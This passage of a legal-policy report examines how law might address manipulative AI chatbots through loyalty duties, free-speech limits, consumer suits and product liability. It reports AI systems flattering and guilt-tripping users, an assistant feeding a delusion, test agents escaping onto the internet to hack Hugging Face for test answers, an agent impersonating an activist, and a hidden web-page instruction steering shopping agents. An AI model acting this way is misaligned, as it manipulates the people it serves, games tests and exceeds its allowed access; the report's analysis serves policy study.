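Disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent, because most borrowers will never learn about the payment. If one in ten makes a successful claim, the provider keeps $540 of every $600 on average. Legislators could add penalties or make the payments easier to discover. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) reports that there is no rule or standard mechanism for disclosing conflicts of interest at companies that develop and deploy AI agents. A draft AI Advertising Disclosure Act from Rep. Magaziner (2026) would require companies to keep a register of each commercial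 arrangement that influences AI-generated content, and would forbid them to present sponsored content as the product of "organic AI reasoning".

### Bills that impose loyalty

No American state appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty for chatbots. Public Citizen's tracker, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, had more than 80 entries in May 2026 and labeled only one "Duty of Loyalty," a North Carolina bill from 2025. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Burgin, introduced a new version in 2026. Another senator tried to add the duty to a different bill, but the Senate tabled the amendment, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026).

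The new version, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), closely follows Richards and Hartzog. It would bar chatbot providers from processing data or designing systems in ways that "significantly conflict with trusting parties' best interests", and from influencing users towards results that go against those interests. Providers of companion chatbots would also need reasonably effective systems to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and would have to put users' wellbeing ahead of keeping them as customers.

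The bill would probably cover the bank, because it applies to any provider of chatbot services with annual revenue above $100,000. But it lacks much of what makes fiduciary law useful against manipulation. The clause on influence covers only bad results, so an annuity that suited the man would not breach it. A private claimant must have suffered an "injury in fact", and would receive the greater of actual damages and $1,000 per violation. The bill does not mention disgorgement, though a court could order other relief it thought appropriate. A legislator who wants the advantages of fiduciary law should add a ban on undisclosed conflicts and an express right to recover profits.

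ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, criticised the 2025 bill as too sweeping and preferred narrower rules on disclosure and testing. The criticism has some merit, because the new version also gives judges little help in deciding what a user's best interests are. It defines them as the interests affected when a user entrusts a platform with "data, labor, or attention", which could cover almost any interest.

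Sen. Warner (2026) released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act under which AI agents would owe their users a duty of loyalty. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that users could not waive the protections, which include bans on self-dealing and on using users' data for advertising. The firm expects these duties to push providers away from advertising and towards subscriptions or flat fees. If so, the draft would answer part of Khan and Pozen's objection by changing the business model. Subscriptions would remove the lender's commission, but a companion app would still profit from making people dependent.

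The draft would also let people send an outside agent into any platform with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents to Amazon* reports that a platform's own agent would owe the consumer a "duty of care". Legislators should not treat care as a substitute for loyalty. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) describes a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to children. Such a duty could prevent serious injuries but would not forbid a hidden commission that did no provable harm.

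Other legislators would restrict advertising directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Valerie Foushee, would bar providers from using someone's chats to choose or customise an advertisement. The bill's definition of an advertisement includes any statement that promotes a product in exchange for payment to the provider, so the ban would probably cover the café owner's loan. It would probably not cover the bank's assistant, because the bank was promoting its own annuity and the bill exempts chatbots that can discuss only a narrow subject. A similar New Jersey bill was still in committee in November, according to Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026).

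Foushee's bill would also forbid providers to imply that a chatbot's output is equivalent to advice from a certified financial fiduciary. This would stop a chatbot from claiming to be loyal, but wouldn't require it to be.

### Whose assistant is it?

In ordinary agency law, each agent has an identifiable principal, the person it acts for. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that developers, hosts, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so it is unclear to whom it should be loyal. When a bank deploys an assistant, the bank signs the contract with the provider and writes the instructions, but the customer confides in the assistant. If loyalty followed the contract, pressing the customer to buy would serve the bank well.

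A better model is the rule for lawyers whom insurers pay to defend policyholders. The policyholder is still a client, and the insurer may not interfere with the lawyer's judgement. A legislature could likewise make a bank's customer the client even though the bank pays for the assistant. But it should not do this for every shop's chatbot, because a clerk who openly works for a shop has no duty to send customers to a cheaper competitor.

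A reasonable test is whether the business invites customers to rely on the assistant for personal advice. The man asked whether he should move his savings, and the assistant used what he had told it about his life to answer. The bank could have avoided an adviser's duty if the assistant had said that it only sold the bank's own products and had not brought up his brother.

Insurance regulation already takes a middle course. Nearly every state has a rule, based on a 2020 model regulation, that requires those who recommend annuities to act in the consumer's best interest. But the model expressly does not impose fiduciary standards or give consumers a right to sue.

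The bank should owe the main duty, because it knows what it earns from each sale. The provider could owe a narrower duty to refuse instructions that would make an assistant work against the people who rely on it. Stanford HAI recommends a duty of loyalty for both developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in finance and health care.

### A user who wants flattery

Loyalty to people's interests may mean refusing what they ask for. Suppose a woman asks a companion app to tell her that her novel is brilliant, because she is thinking of leaving her job to write. A lawyer's client chooses the goal, but the lawyer must give candid advice about it. Similarly, the app could encourage her to keep writing and still tell her that the novel needs work before she resigns. Erickson would let a fiduciary assistant give people information about vaping, for example, since its role is to advise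 them rather than be a moral authority.

Praise becomes disloyal when the provider uses it to serve itself. Some sycophancy arises by accident in training, but a provider that learns that flattery keeps people subscribing, and keeps it for that reason, has a conflict of interest. Its own trials could show how much it gained. If flattery raised the share of a million subscribers who renewed from 50 to 53 per cent, and each paid $120 a year, the extra revenue would be

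0.03 × 1,000,000 × $120 = $3.6 million a year.

A court could start from that figure and subtract the cost of serving the extra subscribers.

An adult could still choose a flattering companion after a clear explanation, although consent means less from someone who already depends on the app. New York has taken that choice away from children. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that a law signed on 28 October restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, including flattery and simulated emotion.

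A duty to protect people from what they want also gives companies more power over them. The North Carolina bill would require providers to detect emotional dependence, which would mean monitoring intimate conversations and deciding which attachments were unhealthy. A ban on profiting from dependence would require less surveillance than a duty to detect it.

### People outside the relationship

A duty of loyalty protects people who place their trust in the provider, so it does little for a voter who reads propaganda that someone else produced with a chatbot. The propagandist is the provider's user, and an assistant more loyal to him would write better propaganda. Lawyers may not help their clients commit crimes or fraud, and a statute could set the same limit for AI agents, but much propaganda is legal and would still be allowed.

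A broader version of Balkin's idea would protect some outsiders. An essay quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2020) proposes making digital companies fiduciaries towards their users and "any persons whose data they collect". This might include the contacts of the Iranian activist whom a Claude-based agent impersonated, because their messages passed through the system. But Anthropic would then owe loyalty both to the impersonators and to the people they were deceiving. A lawyer with that conflict would have to stop acting for at least one side, whereas a provider may not know the conflict exists until it investigates. The voter would still have no claim unless the provider had also collected data about him.

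## How free speech law limits each route

A hidden sales pitch and a companion app's message urging a user to stay are both made of words, and in the United States the First Amendment limits the government's power to punish words. The limit applies to statutes, agency orders and damages in private lawsuits. It does not stop an AI provider from closing a propagandist's account, because the provider is a private company.

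If a rule depends on what someone says, American courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must then prove that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely can. A rule that discriminates by viewpoint, favouring one opinion over another, almost always fails. Fraud, defamation and a few other long-recognised categories of speech get little protection. Manipulation is not among them, and the Supreme Court is very reluctant to add new ones.

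### Whether a chatbot's words are speech, and whose

In *Garcia*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, the company's two main arguments were that courts had regularly dismissed suits blaming media companies for a suicide or killing, and that users had a right to receive what the chatbot said.

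Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom Oklahoma barred from buying beer. But she asked why a language model's output was speech at all. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and other familiar devices. Conway said it had not explained how its chatbots did the same.

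Conway relied instead on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. If a platform's owner writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the owner's choice. If the owner tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the tool determines which posts are hateful, perhaps no human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI resembled the second case and was "not prepared" to call its output speech at that stage. She left the question open, although Tech Justice Law Project, which worked on Garcia's side, summarised the ruling as finding that the outputs "are not protected speech".

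Clay Calvert, a media law scholar, objected in AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) that Barrett was writing about sorting other people's posts, whereas Character.AI produces new sentences. He added that if the users' right to listen is at stake, it doesn't matter whether the company made an editorial choice. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman wrote that words strung together are clearly speech, and that the only real question was who was speaking. Bambauer wrote in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* that Florida obviously could not ban ChatGPT from criticising the state's governor.

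On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model generates text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. It compared the First Amendment to copyright law, which does not protect work that no human created. This argument is strongest for behaviour that nobody chose, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. But someone who asks a chatbot about the governor's record has the same interest in an uncensored answer whether or not anyone intended each sentence. Calvert and Bambauer have the better case, and a regulator should plan as if courts will eventually agree with them.

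The company's choice to argue from its users' rights was also tactical. Goldman points out that it let the company avoid saying whether it was publishing the words itself, since admitting that it was could hurt it in a defamation case. The bank in the annuity conversation would find that question harder to avoid because it told its assistant to sell. The sales pitch is plainly the bank's own speech, but sales pitches get less protection than most speech.

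The settlement in *Garcia* left the question unanswered. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expects that full protection would defeat most injury claims unless the claimant could prove incitement, meaning speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. That may overstate the effect, because the law can punish some false statements no matter who or what produces them. In July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

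The suits over the Florida State University shooting may produce the next ruling. OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, Law360 reports. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the reply of a woman whose husband died in the attack and who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. The dispute was still before a federal court in October 2026. Even if she wins, the ruling may not help people whom a chatbot has manipulated, because courts have long treated practical help with a crime differently from talk that changes someone's mind. Florida's own suit against OpenAI will proceed separately, because a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

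Providers probably cannot rely on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects online services from being held liable as publishers of content that someone else provided. The law does not protect anyone who is even partly responsible for creating the content, and a chatbot's provider supplies the system that composes each reply. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and the two members of Congress who wrote the law have said the same. It is less clear whether the law applies when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word or speaks as a character that a user wrote. A provider that defends a chatbot's replies as its own speech may also weaken its claim to Section 230 protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression.

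### False claims and persuasive truths

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading commercial claims, so consumer protection agencies are safest from free speech challenges when they target such claims. If OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT's safety misled customers, as several states allege, the company cannot defend them as free speech.

The bank's assistant is a harder case because everything it said was true. Courts review limits on truthful advertising under a test from *Central Hudson* (1980). The government must show that it has a substantial interest, that the rule directly advances it, and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. A randomised trial showing that remarks about bereavement impair customers' understanding would be good evidence on the second point.

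But it would not be enough for the trial to show that the remarks increase sales. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of what doctors prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont believed the tailored pitches worked too well, but the Court held that a state may not restrict speech because it is persuasive. An agency will probably lose if it describes manipulation simply as very effective persuasion, but it has a better chance if it can show that customers misunderstood what they were buying.

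A companion app's "Please don't leave" may not be commercial speech, since courts apply that label mainly to speech that proposes a transaction. An app that offers a blurred selfie only subscribers can see clearly is selling something, but an unfairness case over a message that only asks a lonely user to stay could face strict scrutiny.

Governments can more easily require companies to disclose facts than restrict what they say. Courts generally allow rules that make companies state factual and uncontroversial information about a product, such as "You are talking to an AI" or "A lender paid for this recommendation". A required notice that "this chatbot is designed to manipulate you" would not qualify, because the provider would dispute it.

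### Features that can change without silencing an idea

Product liability claims have the best chance when they target features rather than ideas. Conway drew this distinction when she treated Character.AI as a product. Goldman calls it illusory, arguing that nobody can explain what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does. He cites *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The judge thought that calling Roblox "addictive" was just another way of calling it engaging, and that speech deserves the most protection when it has an impact.

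Goldman is right about some features, such as a chatbot's human mannerisms. But a provider could delete a stored memory, stop training on users' thumbs-up ratings or block messages late at night without limiting the ideas the chatbot can express. Goldman also argued in May 2025 that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks, because the government may not require them. The next month the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites. The ruling concerned sexual material that minors have no right to see, so it does not settle whether a state can require age checks for every chatbot.

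Providers may reply that training is an editorial choice, like a newspaper's choice of columnists. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as expression. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. A model trained to maximise conversation length resembles such a feed, so a claimant should look for records showing that engagement, rather than any view about what is worth saying, shaped the replies.

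### Professional advice after *Chiles*

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption, common among supporters of a duty of loyalty, that governments may closely regulate what professionals tell their clients. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but let them offer acceptance and support. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

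The Court disagreed by eight votes to one on 31 March 2026. Writing for the majority, Gorsuch held that Colorado was regulating speech by viewpoint, and that calling the speech "treatment" made no difference. Professional speech does not get less protection as a general category, though states can still require professionals to disclose uncontroversial facts in commercial speech and can regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech.

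A legislature therefore cannot avoid the First Amendment by declaring a chatbot's provider to be a fiduciary. A ban on secret commissions should survive, because it regulates a payment and the provider can comply by refusing the money. A broad duty to serve users' "best interests" is more vulnerable, because a court that found a chatbot disloyal for encouraging someone to leave a church would be punishing an opinion about religion.

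*Chiles* also complicates one of the main attractions of fiduciary law, that a client can win without proving a loss. When Colorado compared its law to malpractice suits, the Court replied that malpractice requires proof of an injury, which leaves room for protected speech, while Colorado could punish a counsellor merely for expressing a view. A provider could raise the same objection to an order to surrender its profits when no user was harmed. The best answer is that the Court gives weight to long traditions of regulation, and judges have made disloyal trustees give up their gains for about three centuries.

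The ruling's reach is disputed. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that the ruling "dramatically shrinks" the power of governments and professions to limit what practitioners say. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* calls it the first use of the First Amendment to impose strict scrutiny on a state's protection of children from harmful therapy. In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that a state's power over medical treatment should include treatment that consists of talk.

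Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the majority but suggested a narrower reading. She wrote that a law that regulated the content of counselling without favouring one side would raise "a different and more difficult question". The Court sometimes relaxes its scrutiny of such laws when there is no real risk that the government is suppressing ideas. This passage is the most useful in the case for anyone drafting a rule on chatbots, but only two justices signed it.

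### Security measures and domestic politics

Security measures are most vulnerable to a free speech challenge when they apply to Americans' own political speech. A citizen may use a chatbot to write hundreds of tailored, one-sided messages about immigration. Many of them may even be false, since the Supreme Court held in 2012 that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false. A state also cannot rely on the author's hidden identity, the usual sign of an information operation, because the Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in 1995. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content.

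Foreign propaganda also gets some protection, because Americans have a right to receive it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court held that the government could not make Americans ask for "communist political propaganda" before the post office would deliver it. National security arguments sometimes succeed, as in 2010, when the Court applied strict scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups and upheld it. But that law covered work coordinated with named organisations, not independent advocacy. The TikTok ruling gives little support for restricting propaganda, since it rested on data collection.

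Officials can still publish warnings, sanction foreign operatives and require agents of foreign governments to identify themselves. They may also tell a provider what they have found, but they may not threaten it to make it remove lawful speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this limit in a 2024 case about New York's pressure on insurers that did business with the National Rifle Association.

### The European approach

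European courts apply a different rule, Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects expression but permits restrictions that are set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for a listed purpose, such as national security, health or the rights of others. Judges ask whether a restriction answers a pressing social need and is proportionate to it. They let governments restrict advertising more than political speech, but they sometimes uphold limits on political speech too. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, which an American court would almost certainly have struck down. The European court accepted that wealthy groups might otherwise distort public debate.

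Some human rights lawyers argue that freedom of thought requires governments to regulate manipulation. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows limits on how people manifest their beliefs, but not on their freedom to hold them. Susie Alegre, a barrister, argues that this absolute protection should cover technology that manipulates thought. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, treated impermissible alteration of thought as a possible violation of freedom of thought.

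The argument explains why bypassing someone's judgement is wrong even if the decision turns out well. But an absolute right cannot be balanced against other interests, so every influence that violates it must be unlawful, however mild or useful. A court would have to define the violation very narrowly to avoid banning ordinary advertising, and it would again have to decide which influences count as manipulation, which is difficult. Freedom of thought is more useful as a reason for proportionate regulation under Article 10 than as a separate ban. American courts have usually invoked it against the state, as in a 1969 ruling that the government may not control people's minds by punishing them for what they read at home.

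### A test for drafting rules

An American legislator can test a draft rule by replacing the chatbot's message with its opposite. If the rule would treat the two messages differently, it discriminates by viewpoint and will probably fail in court.

| Draft rule | What triggers it | Same result for the opposite message? | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nothing more once a user has said goodbye | The user's request | Yes | Low |
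| Disclose any payment that affects a recommendation | Money | Yes | Low, if the notice is factual |
| Do not use a disclosed bereavement to sell anything | Private information used in a sale | Yes | Moderate, because of *Sorrell* |
| Do not feign distress when a child tries to leave | An emotional message | Mostly | Moderate, because the rule depends on content |
| Do not flatter users | Praise | No, because criticism is allowed | High |
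| Do not undermine trust in elections | A political opinion | No, because praise of elections is allowed | Very high |

The goodbye rule is the strongest because the user, rather than an official, decides when the messages must stop. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail, reasoning that nobody has a right to press ideas on an unwilling recipient. The rule would also stop a chatbot from replying "I want to say one more thing". It should have an emergency exception so that a chatbot can still give a crisis number to someone who says goodbye because he intends to kill himself.

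Some rules that fail can be rewritten. For example, a legislature could replace a ban on flattery with a rule that forbids a chatbot to change its answer to a factual question to match a user's stated opinion. An inspector would ask the same question twice, posing first as someone who hopes for "yes" and then as someone who hopes for "no", and compare the answers. The rule treats every opinion alike, but it still regulates content, so a court that did not accept Kagan's reasoning might apply strict scrutiny.

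The bereavement rule should also cover every seller and every product. Vermont lost in *Sorrell* partly because it kept prescription records from drug companies' sales staff while letting researchers and others use them. A rule that applied only to banks, or only to annuities, would invite the same objection.

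## Running the same cases through all four framings

A government that sues over a chatbot can plead several legal theories at once. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes ten claims, based on consumer protection law, negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance. None alleges a breach of loyalty or treats manipulation as an attack by an adversary.

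### Florida's ten counts

| Count | What Florida must prove | What it could win |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unfair practices | Conduct that offends public policy and is unethical, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers | Order to stop, penalties, repayment |
| 2. Unconscionable practices | Users had no meaningful choice and got unreasonably one-sided terms | The same |
| 3. Deceptive practices | Claims or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The same |
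| 4. Children's data | OpenAI knowingly collected data from under-13s without their parents' consent | The same, plus a parental consent procedure |
| 5. Negligence | Carelessness that foreseeably caused harm | Damages |
| 6. Gross negligence | Conscious disregard for people's safety | Damages, perhaps punitive |
| 7. Design defect | ChatGPT is a product, its design is unreasonably dangerous, and the design caused harm | Damages, perhaps punitive |
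| 8. Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of known dangers, and this caused harm | Damages, perhaps punitive |
| 9. Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI made false claims about teenagers' safety, and people relied on them | Damages |
| 10. Public nuisance | Harm to the health or safety of the community | Order to end the harm, money |

On the first four counts, Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It only has to show that OpenAI should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Altman is a defendant on every count except the ninth.

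Little of the complaint concerns manipulation. Only two of the ten practices listed in the first count involve it: features that promote compulsive use, and false displays of human emotion that win users' trust and keep them engaged. The rest are practices such as omitting age checks and testing poorly for safety. The most relevant facts concern ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 and switched on by default. Florida alleges that the feature reinforces what users have confided and draws them further in. If usage data supported this, the state would have a reasonable unfairness case. Its deception count is weaker on this point because it treats even ChatGPT's use of "I" as misleading, and few adults think software is a person because it says "I".

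Unconscionability fits manipulation badly because the doctrine is about contract terms. Florida objects that users must take OpenAI's terms or leave them, but someone steered by a chatbot is complaining about the conversation. The count on children's data is weak for a different reason, because Florida's allegation that children can get an account by entering a false date of birth also helps OpenAI argue that it didn't know their age.

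Florida's negligence and product counts concern injuries to other people. A bereaved family can offer one person's transcript and medical history, but the state alleges harm to the general public and would need to prove causation across a population. Florida also describes its safer alternative design vaguely, as a ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features described in this Complaint", which no expert could test. It would do better to name a version of the model that flattered people less. The ninth count alleges that OpenAI knew "or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, which is the language of negligence, and fraud normally requires more.

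Florida's product liability counts depend on ChatGPT being a product, but its consumer counts refer to "the services of their ChatGPT product", wording that OpenAI could also use against the product liability counts.

The count on children's data delayed the case. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint cites a federal children's privacy law. WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026) reports that Florida asked on 10 July to have it sent back to state court, and the federal judge agreed in September. According to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), relying on a breach of federal law was not enough to give the federal court jurisdiction over state consumer claims.

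On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. A judge could write the last order to apply after a user has said goodbye, which would make it easier to defend on free speech grounds than Florida's request about first-person language. Florida argues that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint and "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

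### Public nuisance and California's suit

Public nuisance is an old doctrine that protects rights a whole community shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. The government doesn't have to show that anyone bought anything. If it wins, the court orders whoever caused the problem to abate it, which means ending it or paying for someone else to end it.

Courts disagree about whether nuisance law covers products. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for interiors while knowing the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product. Florida's definition of a nuisance, "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health", is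 broad enough that defendants could raise the same objection.

California used the doctrine against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, over a cyberattack. In July, experimental agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

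The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring, and endangered them by removing safeguards from models it knew to be unpredictable. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack foreseeable. California is therefore using a consumer statute to respond to a security problem. A security agency would normally treat the provider as an ally against the attacker, but California holds the provider responsible for the attack.

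The penalties could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 occasions on which OpenAI has allegedly admitted losing control of its agents during testing, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

Counting each misled customer would give a much larger figure. But the court orders matter more than the money because they could require OpenAI to change how it tests models. OpenAI says it has already begun to isolate its tests better and monitor them more closely. A company spokesperson told Boone (2026) that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court appears to have ruled on the claims yet.

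These agents attacked computers rather than manipulating people, but California could have brought almost the same suit if they had talked Hugging Face employees into handing over passwords. Nuisance law fits such a case because the victims were not OpenAI's customers. It fits ordinary manipulation by a chatbot less well, because each person is harmed in a private conversation and the state would struggle to name the shared right. An order to stop flattering users might also restrict speech, which an order to contain hacking agents does not.

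### A foreign bot network before an election

Suppose a contractor for a foreign government opens 2,000 social media accounts in the names of invented local residents three weeks before an American election. The contractor uses an ordinary chatbot subscription to write posts from these accounts and argue with undecided voters.

Under the security framing, the contractor and the government behind it are responsible. The chatbot's provider knows what the contractor asked for, and the social media platform knows which voters replied, so investigators need records from both. The platform can close the accounts once there is evidence that they share an operator, but sanctions require identifying that operator. Neither measure helps voters who have already spent an hour arguing with the chatbot. The platform could write to them, as Twitter did in 2018 to about 1.4 million people who had interacted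 with Russian accounts, but the usual procedure does not require it.

A consumer agency would have few grounds to act. In 2019 the FTC acted against Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and subscribers, so it might pursue a contractor that also sold fake endorsements to businesses. It would need sales records and could obtain an order to stop the sales, but it probably could not act against the political posts. The agency could also pursue the chatbot's provider if the provider had falsely advertised that its monitoring kept foreign propagandists out. That would make the advertising more accurate, but only long after the election.

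Product liability law gives these voters no claim, because a changed opinion is not an injury. The framing is more useful for prevention. If the EU's AI Office found that the provider had released the model without testing it for mass manipulation, the office could demand the tests, although its rules protect European voters rather than American ones.

Under a duty of loyalty, the voters could not prove a breach or recover any profit, because they never placed any trust in the provider.

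### A companion app that makes users feel guilty

A companion app's staff test three replies to users who say goodnight. They keep "I'll just sit here in the dark, then" because people who receive it stay longest.

The record of that test is the most important evidence in the case. A consumer agency could use it to show that the message changes behaviour and that the company knew. It would still have to prove substantial injury, which is easier if users paid for the extra time or lost a lot of sleep. The agency could then get an order against the message, and perhaps penalties or refunds. The order should cover every attempt to delay a user who is leaving, not just this message.

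A user who developed depression could sue the provider over the design and win damages, but she would need a diagnosis, her transcripts and evidence that the app contributed to her illness. Someone who only stayed up too late would get nothing. Washington's law will forbid this tactic with minors from 2027, whether or not anyone falls ill, but adults there will have to rely on general consumer law.

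If a legislature had imposed a duty of loyalty, the test record alone would prove a conflict of interest, because the staff chose the message to serve the company. A court could then take the profit even if no user could show a loss. Without such a statute, a judge would probably see the company as an entertainment business that has no relationship of trust with its customers.

A security analyst would find no intruder and end the investigation. If a Chinese company owned the app, Congress could force a sale, but the new owner could keep the message.

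### An assistant that feeds a delusion

A retired surveyor tells a general-purpose AI assistant that he can predict earthquakes from the behaviour of his neighbours' dogs. Over two months, the assistant calls his method original, helps him draft warnings to the governor and never suggests that he might be unwell. He spends $40,000 on sensors and ends up in hospital. The provider had trained the model on users' ratings, and nobody there wanted it to encourage delusions.

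Product liability works best here because it does not require proof of a bad motive. The provider is liable if the surveyor can prove that the design was defective and contributed to his illness. His lawyers should run his messages through an earlier version of the model many times. If that version usually questioned his theory and the newer one usually praised it, they would have evidence of both a defect and a safer alternative. Damages could cover his treatment, and he could argue that they should also cover the $40,000 because his illness led him to spend it.

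A consumer agency could act if the provider had advertised the assistant as a reliable guide to health or science. It would compare the advertisements with internal test results and could win penalties and corrected advertising, but neither would pay the surveyor's medical bills. If the agency alleged unfairness instead, it could seek a change to the model, but it would need to show how often the same thing happens to other people.

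A duty of loyalty is harder to apply, because the provider did not gain much from this man. His claim is stronger if company records show that staff knew the ratings made the model flatter people and left it that way to retain subscribers. He could then ask for the profit from that decision. If staff were careless, his complaint would be about a lack of care rather than disloyalty.

Under the security framing, this case has no wrongdoer. The framing could still be somewhat useful, because the provider's threat team already reviews conversations for signs of misuse and could pass on cases like this one. The team could also record the combination of long memory and constant agreement as a vulnerability for engineers to fix.

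These routes do little for users whom the assistant has made slightly worse at judging their own ideas. These users have no diagnosis, and most will never notice the change.

### A shopping agent that favours paying sellers

A woman asks a shopping agent for the best heater under $200. The agent puts sellers at the top of its list if they pay its provider 8 per cent of each sale. It recommends a $190 heater from one of these sellers and leaves out a similar $130 model.

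Under today's law, this is mainly a consumer protection case. The provider is responsible, and so is any shop that deploys the agent and hides the arrangement. Investigators need the contracts with sellers, and they can run the same request with the payments switched on and off. A judge could order disclosure and refunds. Since disclosure may leave most of the steering in place, the agency should also ask for rankings that ignore payment.

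A duty of loyalty would forbid the hidden payment even if the woman liked her heater. The provider could have to surrender its commission, which on this sale is

0.08 × $190 = $15.20.

Her own loss is up to $60, the difference in price. Few people would sue over either sum, so a public agency or a group of buyers would have to bring a claim covering many sales.

Product liability would not help her unless the heater caused a fire. If it did, the manufacturer would be the obvious defendant, and the provider might be another if its agent had ignored a safety recall because the seller was paying. She would need proof that the agent had access to the recall notice.

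The case would belong to the security framing if the seller had paid nothing and instead hidden an instruction on its web page telling AI agents to recommend its heater. The provider would then be partly a victim. It could block the page and warn other providers, though it would still owe its customers an explanation if it had known about the weakness for months.

The four framings leave out honest sellers who lose sales because they refuse to pay. These sellers might complain under competition law, which none of the framings covers.

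| Case | Cognitive security | Consumer protection | Product safety | Fiduciary duty | Left unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election bots | Foreign operator: closed accounts, warnings, sanctions | A contractor that also sells fake endorsements: order to stop | Provider, if it skipped required tests: further testing | Nobody | Voters already influenced |
| Guilt-tripping companion | Nobody | Provider: order to stop, penalties, refunds | Provider, if a user falls ill: damages | Provider, if a statute applies: surrendered profit | Adults who lose time but stay well |
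| Delusion | Nobody, though a threat team may notice it | Provider, if it oversold the assistant: penalties, corrected claims | Provider: damages | Provider, if it kept the flattery for profit | Users with slightly worse judgement |
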